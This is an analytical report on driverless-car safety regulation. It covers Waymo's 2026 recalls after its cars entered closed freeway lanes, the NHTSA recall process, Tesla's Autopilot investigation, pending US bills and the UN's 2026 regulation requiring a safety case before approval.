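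If Waymo's statement is accurate, its cars improved substantially about four months after the company declared the remedy complete, probably because of further changes. NHTSA took almost 13 months on an evaluation it aims to finish in eight. If the agency meets its eight-month target for the recall query, it will decide in July 2027 whether the November 2025 update was adequate, more than 21 months after the incident in Atlanta.

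## Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed for construction. Waymo recalled the software in June and returned the cars to freeways within weeks, but more incidents followed, as they had after the school bus recall. By the time Waymo issued another recall in November, California had banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

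Waymo began offering freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Mistakes are more dangerous at freeway speeds. With the same half-second reaction and hard braking assumed earlier for the residential street, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 75 metres from 65 mph. People working in a closed lane may have only a row of cones between them and traffic.

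Freeway construction zones were an easy hazard to foresee. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls them "a daily feature of American freeways" and concludes that the service was not ready for them. Waymo also had plenty of time to encounter them, since a spokesperson told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that its cars had driven on California freeways for years before public rides began. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California regulators, includes freeways at all speed limits. It excludes roads with widespread snow or ice but not construction zones, so the cars had to be able to handle them.

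### Thirteen entries on three days

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company made operational changes to improve how the cars identified and responded to closures. The restriction applied only in Phoenix, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

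A restriction in one city was too narrow, because Waymo's cars elsewhere used the same driving system. On May 18, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one, said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026). On May 19, Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere.

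All 13 entries happened on just three days. Shared software makes such clusters likely, so the 13 entries may represent only a few independent failures. Likewise, if a hundred cars pass one closure correctly, engineers learn little about how the cars would handle a different one.

### Why a car would drive between cones

Waymo's recall report does not specify whether the software prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of the construction zone, failed to recognise the zone, or did both. The space for a fuller description of the cause is blank, as it is in the flood report.

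The two faults can combine, as in this invented example. Suppose the planning software gives each possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest total. Staying beside a lorry that is merging too closely carries a penalty of 8, and crossing a line of cones into an empty lane carries a penalty of 5, so the car crosses the cones. Engineers can prevent this by raising the penalty for a closed lane to 20, provided the software recognises that the lane is closed. If it estimates only a 20% chance of closure, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is still less than 8, and the car crosses the cones.

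Waymo's June update dealt with both faults. According to the amended report NHTSA received on July 2, the update improved the recognition of construction zones, changed their priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. Slowing down is a useful backup because it can reduce the harm after the car has made a mistake, but it works only if the car notices the zone.

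Testers would have needed to combine a line of cones with a second hazard, such as a merging lorry, to catch the priority fault before release. A car could have passed a separate test for each hazard and still failed when it met both at once. Waymo's August 2025 release failed around school buses in a similar way.

### The cars return, and so does the problem

Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and resumed freeway driving from June 25. By June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Waymo's report lists 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems in the recall, all those capable of driving on freeways without a human.

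The new entries into closed freeway lanes began on October 1, according to press accounts of the second recall report. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight incidents between then and November 6, when Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three more cars entered lanes marked off with cones on November 9.

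In early November a Waymo car also tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo car briefly moved onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. The June update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the update might have made no difference on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

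On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless vehicles on any of the state's freeways, under both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

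Waymo filed its second freeway recall, 26E086, on November 19. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. As in the flood recall, the interim remedy is to keep the cars away from the hazard. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

It is unclear why the June correction did not solve the problem. Wilkins quotes a description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of other hazards. Perhaps Waymo had fixed the priorities but the software still failed to recognise some closures.

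If the list of incidents is complete, the cars went 14 weeks after their return without entering a closed lane, then did so 11 times in 40 days. At the autumn rate, they would have entered closed lanes about 27 times in those 14 weeks, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even if such incidents cluster. This raises another possibility, that something had changed by October, such as the software, the amount of freeway driving or the cars themselves. The June recall left out sixth-generation systems because only the recalled cars could then drive on freeways without a human.

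### A recall over hand signals

The other recall Waymo filed on November 19 concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police. This suggests that the software treated the instruction as over once the car could no longer detect the officer. Lorries often pass between an officer and a car, and a developer could easily stage this on a test track.

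Waymo finished installing the fix for this fault on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Nothing published so far shows how well the fix works.

### Why the counts differ

For April 19, CBT News counted eight further events in Phoenix, while The Washington Times and Waymo's report to NHTSA give five. Waymo's figure is the better one to use because its report is the primary source, and it produces the total of 13 that TNW also gives. But 13 may be too low, since Waymo said its committee had considered "these and other events" when it suspended freeway driving in May.

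The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. That is the figure from the June recall, so someone probably copied it. The later total of 4,488 includes sixth-generation cars.

The November dates are harder to reconcile. The DMV based its decision partly on three cars entering a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this incident to November 5 and the traffic break to the following day. KQED, writing on Tuesday, November 17, placed both in the previous week, which fits the three entries on November 9 in the recall report. The total is 11 either way, because three cars on November 5 would presumably be among the first eight. The DMV acted either two or six days after the Burlingame incident.

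The sources also give different dates for Waymo's return to freeways. According to Waymo's report, the company "began to resume" the service on June 25, but MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. Both could be right if Waymo restored the service gradually.

### A patch, a narrower domain and a restricted permit

Waymo and California used three tools against the same hazard.

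| | Software update | Narrower operational design domain (ODD) | Permit restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | Waymo | Waymo | The DMV |
| How quickly it began | 29 days after the May 18 entries | One day after them | Two or six days after the Burlingame incident |
| What it changes | How the car behaves at a closure | Whether the car drives on freeways at all | Whether Waymo may operate it there |
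| Where it applies | Every updated car | Wherever Waymo chooses | California |
| Who can end it | Waymo, by changing the software again | Waymo | The DMV |

Only the software update can remove the fault, but it is the slowest remedy and the hardest to judge from outside the company, because an incomplete fix can appear to work for months. Keeping the cars off freeways, like keeping them out of heavy rain, only gains time. It also makes some trips longer and moves more driving onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

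A company can lift a voluntary restriction when it thinks it should. Waymo's statement of its operational design domain (ODD) allows it to adjust where and when its cars drive. This let the company act within a day in May, but also left it to judge its own correction in June. The version of the recall report that NHTSA received on June 17 described the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". NHTSA received the detailed description on July 2, a week after the cars had begun returning to freeways.

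NHTSA reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) that it must submit eight quarterly follow-up reports and then three annual ones. But such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received a remedy, and Waymo had updated all its cars before the first one was due.

The DMV has put the burden of proof on Waymo, as it did on Cruise when it suspended that company's driverless permits in 2023. This restriction is narrower, because Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets. A regulator that can withdraw one part of a permit may be willing to act sooner, since doing so disrupts the company and its passengers less.

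The main weakness of the permit restriction is that the DMV has no authority outside California. Waymo chose to stop in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and the California order does not prevent it from resuming there with the same software. NHTSA could seek a nationwide correction, but it has no permit that it could restrict.

California also lets local emergency officials keep driverless cars away from danger by sending manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, which the cars must then leave or stay out of, according to Sierra Daily News. A similar notice for every lane closure would help cars that fail to recognise cones. But road crews might report a closure late, incorrectly or not at all, so the cars would still need to recognise closures themselves.

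### Waymo's position

Waymo says no collisions or injuries occurred in the closed-lane incidents. It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. It also points to its low rate of serious crashes.

None of the 24 reported entries ended in a collision, but this is only limited reassurance. Even if the entries were independent, they would support only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 12% of entries end in a collision. The entries came in clusters, so the evidence is weaker than that. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. The incidents were rare per mile but not otherwise isolated. They happened in at least two metropolitan areas and continued after corrections in April, June and November.

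In Waymo's favour, people also drive into construction zones, and nobody has published a comparable human rate. If that rate were higher, keeping Waymo off freeways could reduce safety overall. But Waymo would be in the best position to show this, since its cars record the closures they pass and how other drivers behave there.

### Evidence for lifting a restriction

Before the DMV lifts its restriction, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV has not publicly said how much evidence would be enough or given a timeline. As of November 30, the cars were still off the freeways.

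The DMV could reasonably start by requiring Waymo to explain each known entry into a closed lane. Waymo could replay all 24 in simulation and show that the new software stays out of the closed lane every time. This test is necessary but easy to pass once engineers have tuned the software on those cases, so the DMV should also ask for results from closures the engineers did not use, preferably chosen by someone outside the company. These closures should include missing cones, night work, merging traffic and police vehicles.

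Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, so it can collect evidence from real closures without relying on the software alone to protect the crews. As with school buses, failures per encounter are a more useful measure than failures per mile. If the test cars encountered 300 different closures without trying to enter one, Waymo could be 95% confident that the software fails at fewer than 1% of closures like them. At 20 new closures a night, that would take 15 nights.

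But a 1% failure rate is probably too high, because a fleet that met 50 different closures a night would fail at one about every other night. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures, or 150 nights of testing. Even at that rate, the same fleet would fail about once every three weeks. Road tests therefore need support from track tests and simulation, and the cars need to slow down early enough that a mistake is unlikely to injure anyone.

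The DMV could also lift the restriction in stages, starting with a few cars on a few freeways, and require Waymo to report every entry within a day, even if the car hits nothing. A first stage without entries would be limited evidence of safety, because 14 weeks apparently passed without any before those in October. Any permission should therefore apply only to the software and vehicles that Waymo tested, and the company should repeat the closure tests before changing either in a way that could affect the results.

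## United States law: self-certification, recalls and the 2026 bills

California could bar Waymo from its freeways because the company drives there under a state permit. The federal government issues no such permit and relies on manufacturers' self-certification. No federal standard covers how a car should behave at a closed lane, a loading school bus or a flooded road, so NHTSA treats bad driving by software mostly as a safety defect, after the problem is noticed.

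### Standards that assume a human driver

NHTSA designed the federal standards mainly around vehicles that people drive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). That made sense while states tested human drivers, but no federal standard replaces the driving test when software drives.

NHTSA has been working on rules for automated vehicles since 2018. By July 2025 it had finished one of seven rules, a 2022 one on protecting occupants in a crash. In 2020 it asked for comments on a framework for judging how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives, and five years later it was still analysing the comments.

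The agency is now trying again. A strategy published on September 3, 2026 includes "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The strategy creates no binding duties (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*). NHTSA planned to start by asking for public comments in October 2026, and it must publish a formal proposal before it can issue a rule. Even on this schedule, fleets could drive for two more years without a federal standard for their driving.

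Tesla's Cybercab shows that self-certification lets a manufacturer put a car with an unconventional design into service before NHTSA has decided whether it complies with the standards. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A manufacturer of such a car can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and in 2026 the agency granted one for robotaxis without manual controls for the first time. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab complied with every applicable standard. The car began commercial service in Austin on September 3, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply, a position that may turn out to be right.

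NHTSA's power over defects is much broader than its standards. It can act on any fault that creates an unreasonable risk, even if no rule mentions it, and according to the 2026 strategy, breaking a traffic law may be evidence of such a fault. Members of the public can also ask the agency to investigate. In September 2026 the agency received a petition, with three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It began reviewing the allegation on October 9, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Speeding in school zones is easy to test for before release, but under the present system the question reached NHTSA through a petition from the public.

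### Tesla's Autopilot, 2016 to 2026

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, not an ADS, but the same defect law applies to it, and its history covers more than ten years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2016 | Joshua Brown dies near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hits a truck crossing the highway. It is the first known American death with Autopilot in use |
| January 2017 | NHTSA closes its first investigation without finding a defect |
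| September 2017 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommends that makers of Level 2 systems limit them to suitable roads and find better ways to sense whether drivers are paying attention |
| February 2020 | After a death in California, the NTSB urges NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot's risks. Five of the six manufacturers have replied to the 2017 recommendations; Tesla has not |
| August 13, 2021 | NHTSA opens a second investigation, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles |
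| December 12, 2023 | Tesla recalls 2,031,220 cars |
| April 25, 2024 | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the remedy works |

The recall came seven years and seven months after Brown's death. NHTSA spent 28 months of that time on its second investigation, close to its combined target of 26 months for a preliminary evaluation and an engineering analysis. Most of the delay was the four and a half years between the end of the first investigation and the start of the second.

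The agency had also changed how it interpreted the evidence. In 2017 it noted that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, which pointed to an inattentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) treated the same kind of measurement as evidence against the design. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of them it had been visible for five seconds or more. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, nearly twice the distance it needs to stop with a quick reaction and hard braking. Among 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

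Because these drivers had met Tesla's own test of attention, NHTSA concluded that the system did not do enough to keep them engaged. The NTSB had similarly criticised Uber for relying on one operator's attention. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely. Autosteer switched off if a driver adjusted the steering by hand, whereas the other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name Autopilot encouraged people to trust the system too much.

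NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, 29 of them fatal, but these totals overstate the case against Autopilot. The agency set aside 377 of the crashes because the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. The most important were 211 frontal crashes, in which 14 people died. NHTSA based its finding of a defect on a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided. It did not show that Autopilot crashed more often per mile than unassisted drivers, and could not have done so reliably, because the data Tesla receives automatically comes mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags.

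All 14 of those people died after January 2018, by which time the NTSB had asked for better ways to sense drivers' attention. Nobody can say how many of them a better system would have saved. But one fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 was very like Brown's. A Tesla on Autopilot at highway speed struck the side of a truck crossing its path, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

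Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), compared with an average of 73.4% for recalls issued in 2024. It is less clear whether the update made drivers more attentive. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes at the time the agency opened its query, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's early tests found that when something blocked the camera's view, warnings to drivers began at the same point before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The update might therefore have made no difference for a driver who covered the camera.

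NHTSA's eight-month target for completing the query passed in December 2024. The agency does not appear to have announced whether the remedy was adequate, and it is unclear whether the query is still open.

### What states add through permits

Federal law reserves vehicle safety standards largely to NHTSA. Where a federal standard exists, a state cannot impose a different one on the same aspect of a car's performance. States license drivers, register vehicles, enforce traffic law and regulate insurance. Because no federal standard covers driving by software, states have been able to decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads.

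States have used their authority very differently. By June 2025, 34 states had passed laws on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some require a backup driver or a permit, and the permits differ in what they allow. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment, and has used them against both Cruise and Waymo. Arizona did not require Uber to submit an application in 2018. Texas long took a similar approach, but a 2025 law requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless service, largely on the basis of their own statements. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states are also writing rules for driverless trucks, amid public wariness and litigation.

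A permit requirement lets a state question a company before its cars arrive and stop the cars quickly, neither of which NHTSA can do. But few states are likely to have enough specialists to read a hazard analysis closely, and a company can start in whichever state requires the least. A truck developer whose route crosses several states also has to satisfy each of them, and the industry's case for a national law begins with this problem.

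### What H.R. 7390 would require

The main proposal for such a law is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced on February 5, 2026. It would for the first time require every manufacturer of an ADS to write a safety case.

**The safety case.** A manufacturer would need a safety case before it could sell an ADS or introduce it into interstate commerce. The interstate commerce condition matters for companies like Waymo, which sell rides and keep the cars. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It would cover the hardware and software, the operational design domain (ODD), every hazard analysis, and the criteria the company used to judge performance. It would also explain how the ADS meets a list of competencies, which include responding to pedestrians, cyclists,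 emergency vehicles and school buses; obeying traffic law; and stopping safely when it reaches the limits of its ODD.

By September 30, 2027, NHTSA would have to turn this duty into a safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS. Covering each version matters because a software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault. If NHTSA missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to two congressional committees. The draft also has two clauses that mistakenly refer to the competencies in paragraph (5), which covers a report to Congress, instead of paragraph (4), which lists them. Courts would probably read the clauses as referring to paragraph (4), but a manufacturer could use the error to dispute what they require.

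The manufacturer would have to give its safety case to NHTSA on request, but would not have to submit it automatically, publish it or show it to a state. If NHTSA asked only after an incident, a document meant for prevention would become evidence in an investigation. Nothing in the bill would stop the agency from requesting every safety case as soon as the law took effect. With so few developers, it could probably do so, but it would need staff able to identify what the safety cases left out.

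The bill in effect extends self-certification from the vehicle to its driving. The manufacturer would write the safety case, judge it sufficient and start selling. The bill requires neither approval before sale nor an independent assessor. NHTSA could set requirements for the content of a safety case and define the competencies more precisely, and a company without a safety case would face civil penalties. But a company with a poor one could begin service before anyone else had accepted it.

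**Manual controls and testing.** The bill would require driverless passenger vehicles to let someone inside stop the vehicle safely and get out. In return, NHTSA could not require a steering wheel, pedals or other equipment intended only for a human driver. This would settle much of the dispute over the Cybercab. The bill would also let NHTSA authorise companies to carry paying passengers during tests, with limits such as on the number of vehicles, mileage or duration.

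Manufacturers would report to the data repository any crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a tow, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They would also report their mileage every quarter for five years after the rule. The mileage reports would remove the obstacle that prevented the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety from calculating crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

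In other respects the repository would be weaker than the present crash reporting order, which would no longer apply to ADS vehicles. Companies would have to report within 30 days of a crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later, compared with five days now for the most serious crashes. They would still not have to report near misses or traffic violations, so the repository would not have included Waymo's 24 entries into closed freeway lanes, none of which ended in a crash.

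**Limits on state law.** Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, a state could not prohibit the manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling its ADS or introducing it into commerce. States would keep their authority over areas including traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion, and injured people could still sue.

The effect on California's permits is uncertain. They govern where a company may operate, and the prohibition does not mention operation. But the list of powers that states keep does not mention operating permits or licences either, and a company barred from freeways could argue that the state had partly prohibited the introduction of its vehicles into commerce. Courts would have to decide, and the cars might continue to operate in the meantime.

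The bill's limit on state reporting requirements is clearer. States could not require manufacturers to report information about a covered crash, but would get it from the federal repository. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash, before a report would have been due under the bill's timetable. Read literally, the bill would also have stopped the DMV from demanding the full video.

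### The argument over the bill

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo and Zoox, has campaigned for a single national framework. It argues mainly that safety does not change at a state border, so a developer should not have to satisfy a different authority in each state. This argument is persuasive for many of the hazards in the earlier cases. For example, passing a loading school bus is illegal in every state, so 50 separate reviews of how a car recognises one would waste much effort.

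A national framework might not need a new law. Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that federal regulators should build one with the powers they already have. Owens was acting head of NHTSA and now works for the developer Nuro, though he wrote in a personal capacity. The obvious difficulty is that NHTSA already had those powers and has still made slow progress since 2018.

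The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, has long opposed bills that would restrict state rules before NHTSA has set performance standards to replace them. H.R. 7390 is open to the same objection, because its limits on state law would depend only on the manufacturer having developed a safety case, while the federal standard would follow in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a safety case that no official had read could override a state's refusal.

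How much a safety case requirement would improve safety depends on the company. Waymo already writes safety cases, and its cars still passed loading buses and drove into floodwater, so the requirement alone would probably have changed little at Waymo. A company like Uber in 2018 would have to carry out hazard analyses it might otherwise skip, and its engineers would have to write down what protects a pedestrian when the operator looks away. The bill would therefore do most to raise the standards of the least careful developers, provided that it applied to them early enough. Uber's cars were still in testing, and the bill does not make clear whether a manufacturer would need a safety case for vehicles it was only testing.

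The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, wants to make developers disclose safety data that they can now withhold. It also opposes relaxing federal rules for automated trucks while human truckers must still follow them. Its members have jobs to protect, but its argument for disclosure is still sound. By July 2025, 33 companies had given NHTSA voluntary descriptions of their safety measures, and the public could read 27 of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, some in the industry reply that reporting requirements are burdensome and give a misleading picture of how the vehicles perform. Crash counts can mislead without mileage, which is a good reason to publish the mileage as well.

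### Driverless trucks and the state of both bills

OOIDA's members have more at stake in another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a $580 billion, five-year transport package. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks and buses in interstate commerce. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) write in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that the vehicle "performs at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle".

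This criterion is more definite than the absence of unreasonable risk, but harder to prove. Before its first sale, a truck developer will not have accumulated Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, so the standard would have to specify what other evidence is acceptable.

The truck provision also covers remote drivers, who would need the usual commercial qualifications and would have to work in the United States. Time they spent monitoring a truck would count towards their legal limit on driving hours. A committee including labour, industry, police and safety groups would advise on how many trucks one person may oversee. Vehicles carrying mainly children, or hazardous materials that require warning placards, would still need a human operator on board.

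The House has not passed the bill, despite the title of Peters and colleagues' article. Its transport committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on May 22, 2026. According to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), the full House had not debated or voted on it by November 6, when fewer than 20 working days remained before the new Congress. Davis, whose organisation wants a different transport policy, expected no vote in that time. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee from January, wants to start negotiations in 2027 from this bill, so the truck provision may return.

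The SELF DRIVE Act had made less progress. By mid-June the parties on its committee had not reached agreement, although the committee's leaders hoped to add the act to the transport package. As of early December 2026, neither bill is law. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the House and Senate pass them first. A new version of the SELF DRIVE Act would need new dates, because its September 30, 2026 deadline for the repository rule has already gone by.

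### Staged approval on the model of drugs

Two scholarly proposals would give the regulator a larger role than either bill does. In 2018 Alex John London and David Danks of Carnegie Mellon University suggested regulating automated vehicles roughly as the United States regulates new medicines. A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory, then on small groups of people and then on larger ones, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. An ADS would similarly start in simulation and on test tracks, then drive under supervision in limited conditions, which would widen as the evidence improved.

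London and Danks chose this design because an ADS's behaviour depends heavily on its surroundings, so good results on quiet suburban streets are weak evidence of how it will perform on freeways. Under their system, Waymo would have needed a separate decision before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the authority could then have asked for results from closed lanes.

The regulator would need legal power to withhold permission at each stage, which NHTSA does not have for driving behaviour. It would also need to decide in advance what evidence moves a system forward or back, and have access to the data from each stage. Its staff would have to understand that data well enough to disagree with the company.

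Small early stages, like Waymo's own staged releases, are poor at finding rare faults. Drug trials have the same problem. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000, and some drugs turn out to be dangerous after approval. A drug also remains the same compound, whereas an ADS's software may change every month. Restarting the process for every update would lead developers to delay useful corrections, but never restarting it would let a fault like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release escape review. And unlike patients in a trial, a cyclist beside a test car has not consented to take part.

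California's series of permits already broadly resembles this design, and Cruise had passed through it before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The stages protect people only if someone asks the right questions before each new stage, including what the car does after it hits a person.

### Revising the standard after each crash

Fodouop's crash-adaptive regulation would still start with a crash, but investigators would simulate each one, and the authority would use the result to revise the safety standard.

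A recall binds only the company that files it. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise changed how its cars behaved after a collision, but its recall did not require other developers to check whether their own cars might pull over with someone underneath. A revised standard could require every developer to test for this. Investigators could also vary the details of the test, as Volvo did when it simulated 20 versions of Elaine Herzberg's walk across the road, so that developers could not pass by preparing for only one sequence of events.

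The workload looks manageable. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would have about 134 injury crashes to simulate, many of them simple rear-end collisions. The regulator would need complete logs, a simulator it had checked against real crashes, and a way to change the standard quickly.

American law makes the last of these very hard. NHTSA finished one rule on automated vehicles in seven years, and its standards normally apply only to vehicles built after they take effect. Revising a rule because of a crash might therefore leave cars already on the road unchanged, including the one that crashed, unless NHTSA also treated the fault as a defect. Morrison wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, and frequent revision would make that harder. NHTSA might avoid part of the problem by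 keeping the standard fixed and adding new situations to a published set of tests, but manufacturers would probably challenge additions made without the usual consultation.

The simulation could also lead to the wrong rule. After the Cruise crash, an authority might have required every car that hits a person to stay where it is, which would be dangerous on a railway crossing. And if the company's logs were incomplete, the investigators' simulation would be incomplete too.

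In several of the 2026 cases, Waymo's cars drove past loading school buses and into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone. A system triggered only by crashes would have left the standard unchanged, even with a perfect simulator. The authority would also have to act on serious violations and near misses, and require companies to report them.

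## The UN regulation of June 2026: a safety case before approval

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, known as WP.29, approved worldwide requirements for automated driving systems (ADSs). A manufacturer must show that its system is safe before the vehicle enters service, and must then report certain failures even if nobody is hurt. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but the United States, China and Japan also take part.

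### Two instruments and their dates

WP.29 adopted the same technical requirements in two forms because governments belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty, is for countries that use type approval. When one country approves a type of vehicle, the other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR), under a 1998 treaty, is for governments to write into national law. It can work with either type approval or self-certification, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026). Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for the GTR and three abstained, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

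Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of governments object. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gave them six months to do so. In early December 2026, therefore, no authority can yet approve a vehicle under the regulation. Two published accounts gave earlier dates, which are wrong for this regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules would take effect in "roughly one month", while All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had said that the global regulation would come into effect immediately on adoption.

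The GTR entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote, which may explain the word "immediately", but it does not bind manufacturers until a government adopts it. Governments in the 1998 treaty are expected to start the adoption process, and any that decides it cannot adopt the text must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026).

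The United States voted for the GTR, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that the country almost certainly won't copy it into federal law. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but the GTR relies on a safety argument. The GTR could still influence what American regulators and companies regard as good evidence. The safety case in the SELF DRIVE Act is similar but doesn't require approval before sale.

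### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer has to show that it can manage risk through a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with periodic independent audits. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities should check, among other things, who governs safety in the company and whether the people making safety decisions have the right qualifications and experience. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan in 2018, so it would have struggled to pass this stage.

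The safety case is the main part of the application. In it, the company must define the operational design domain (ODD), including the area, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. It must then identify the hazards, explain what it has done about them and support the claim that no unreasonable risk remains.

The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Sidley stresses that a company must understand and explain the limits of its simulator, so that an authority knows how far to trust the results. The authority can also ask for demonstrations, audits and further tests.

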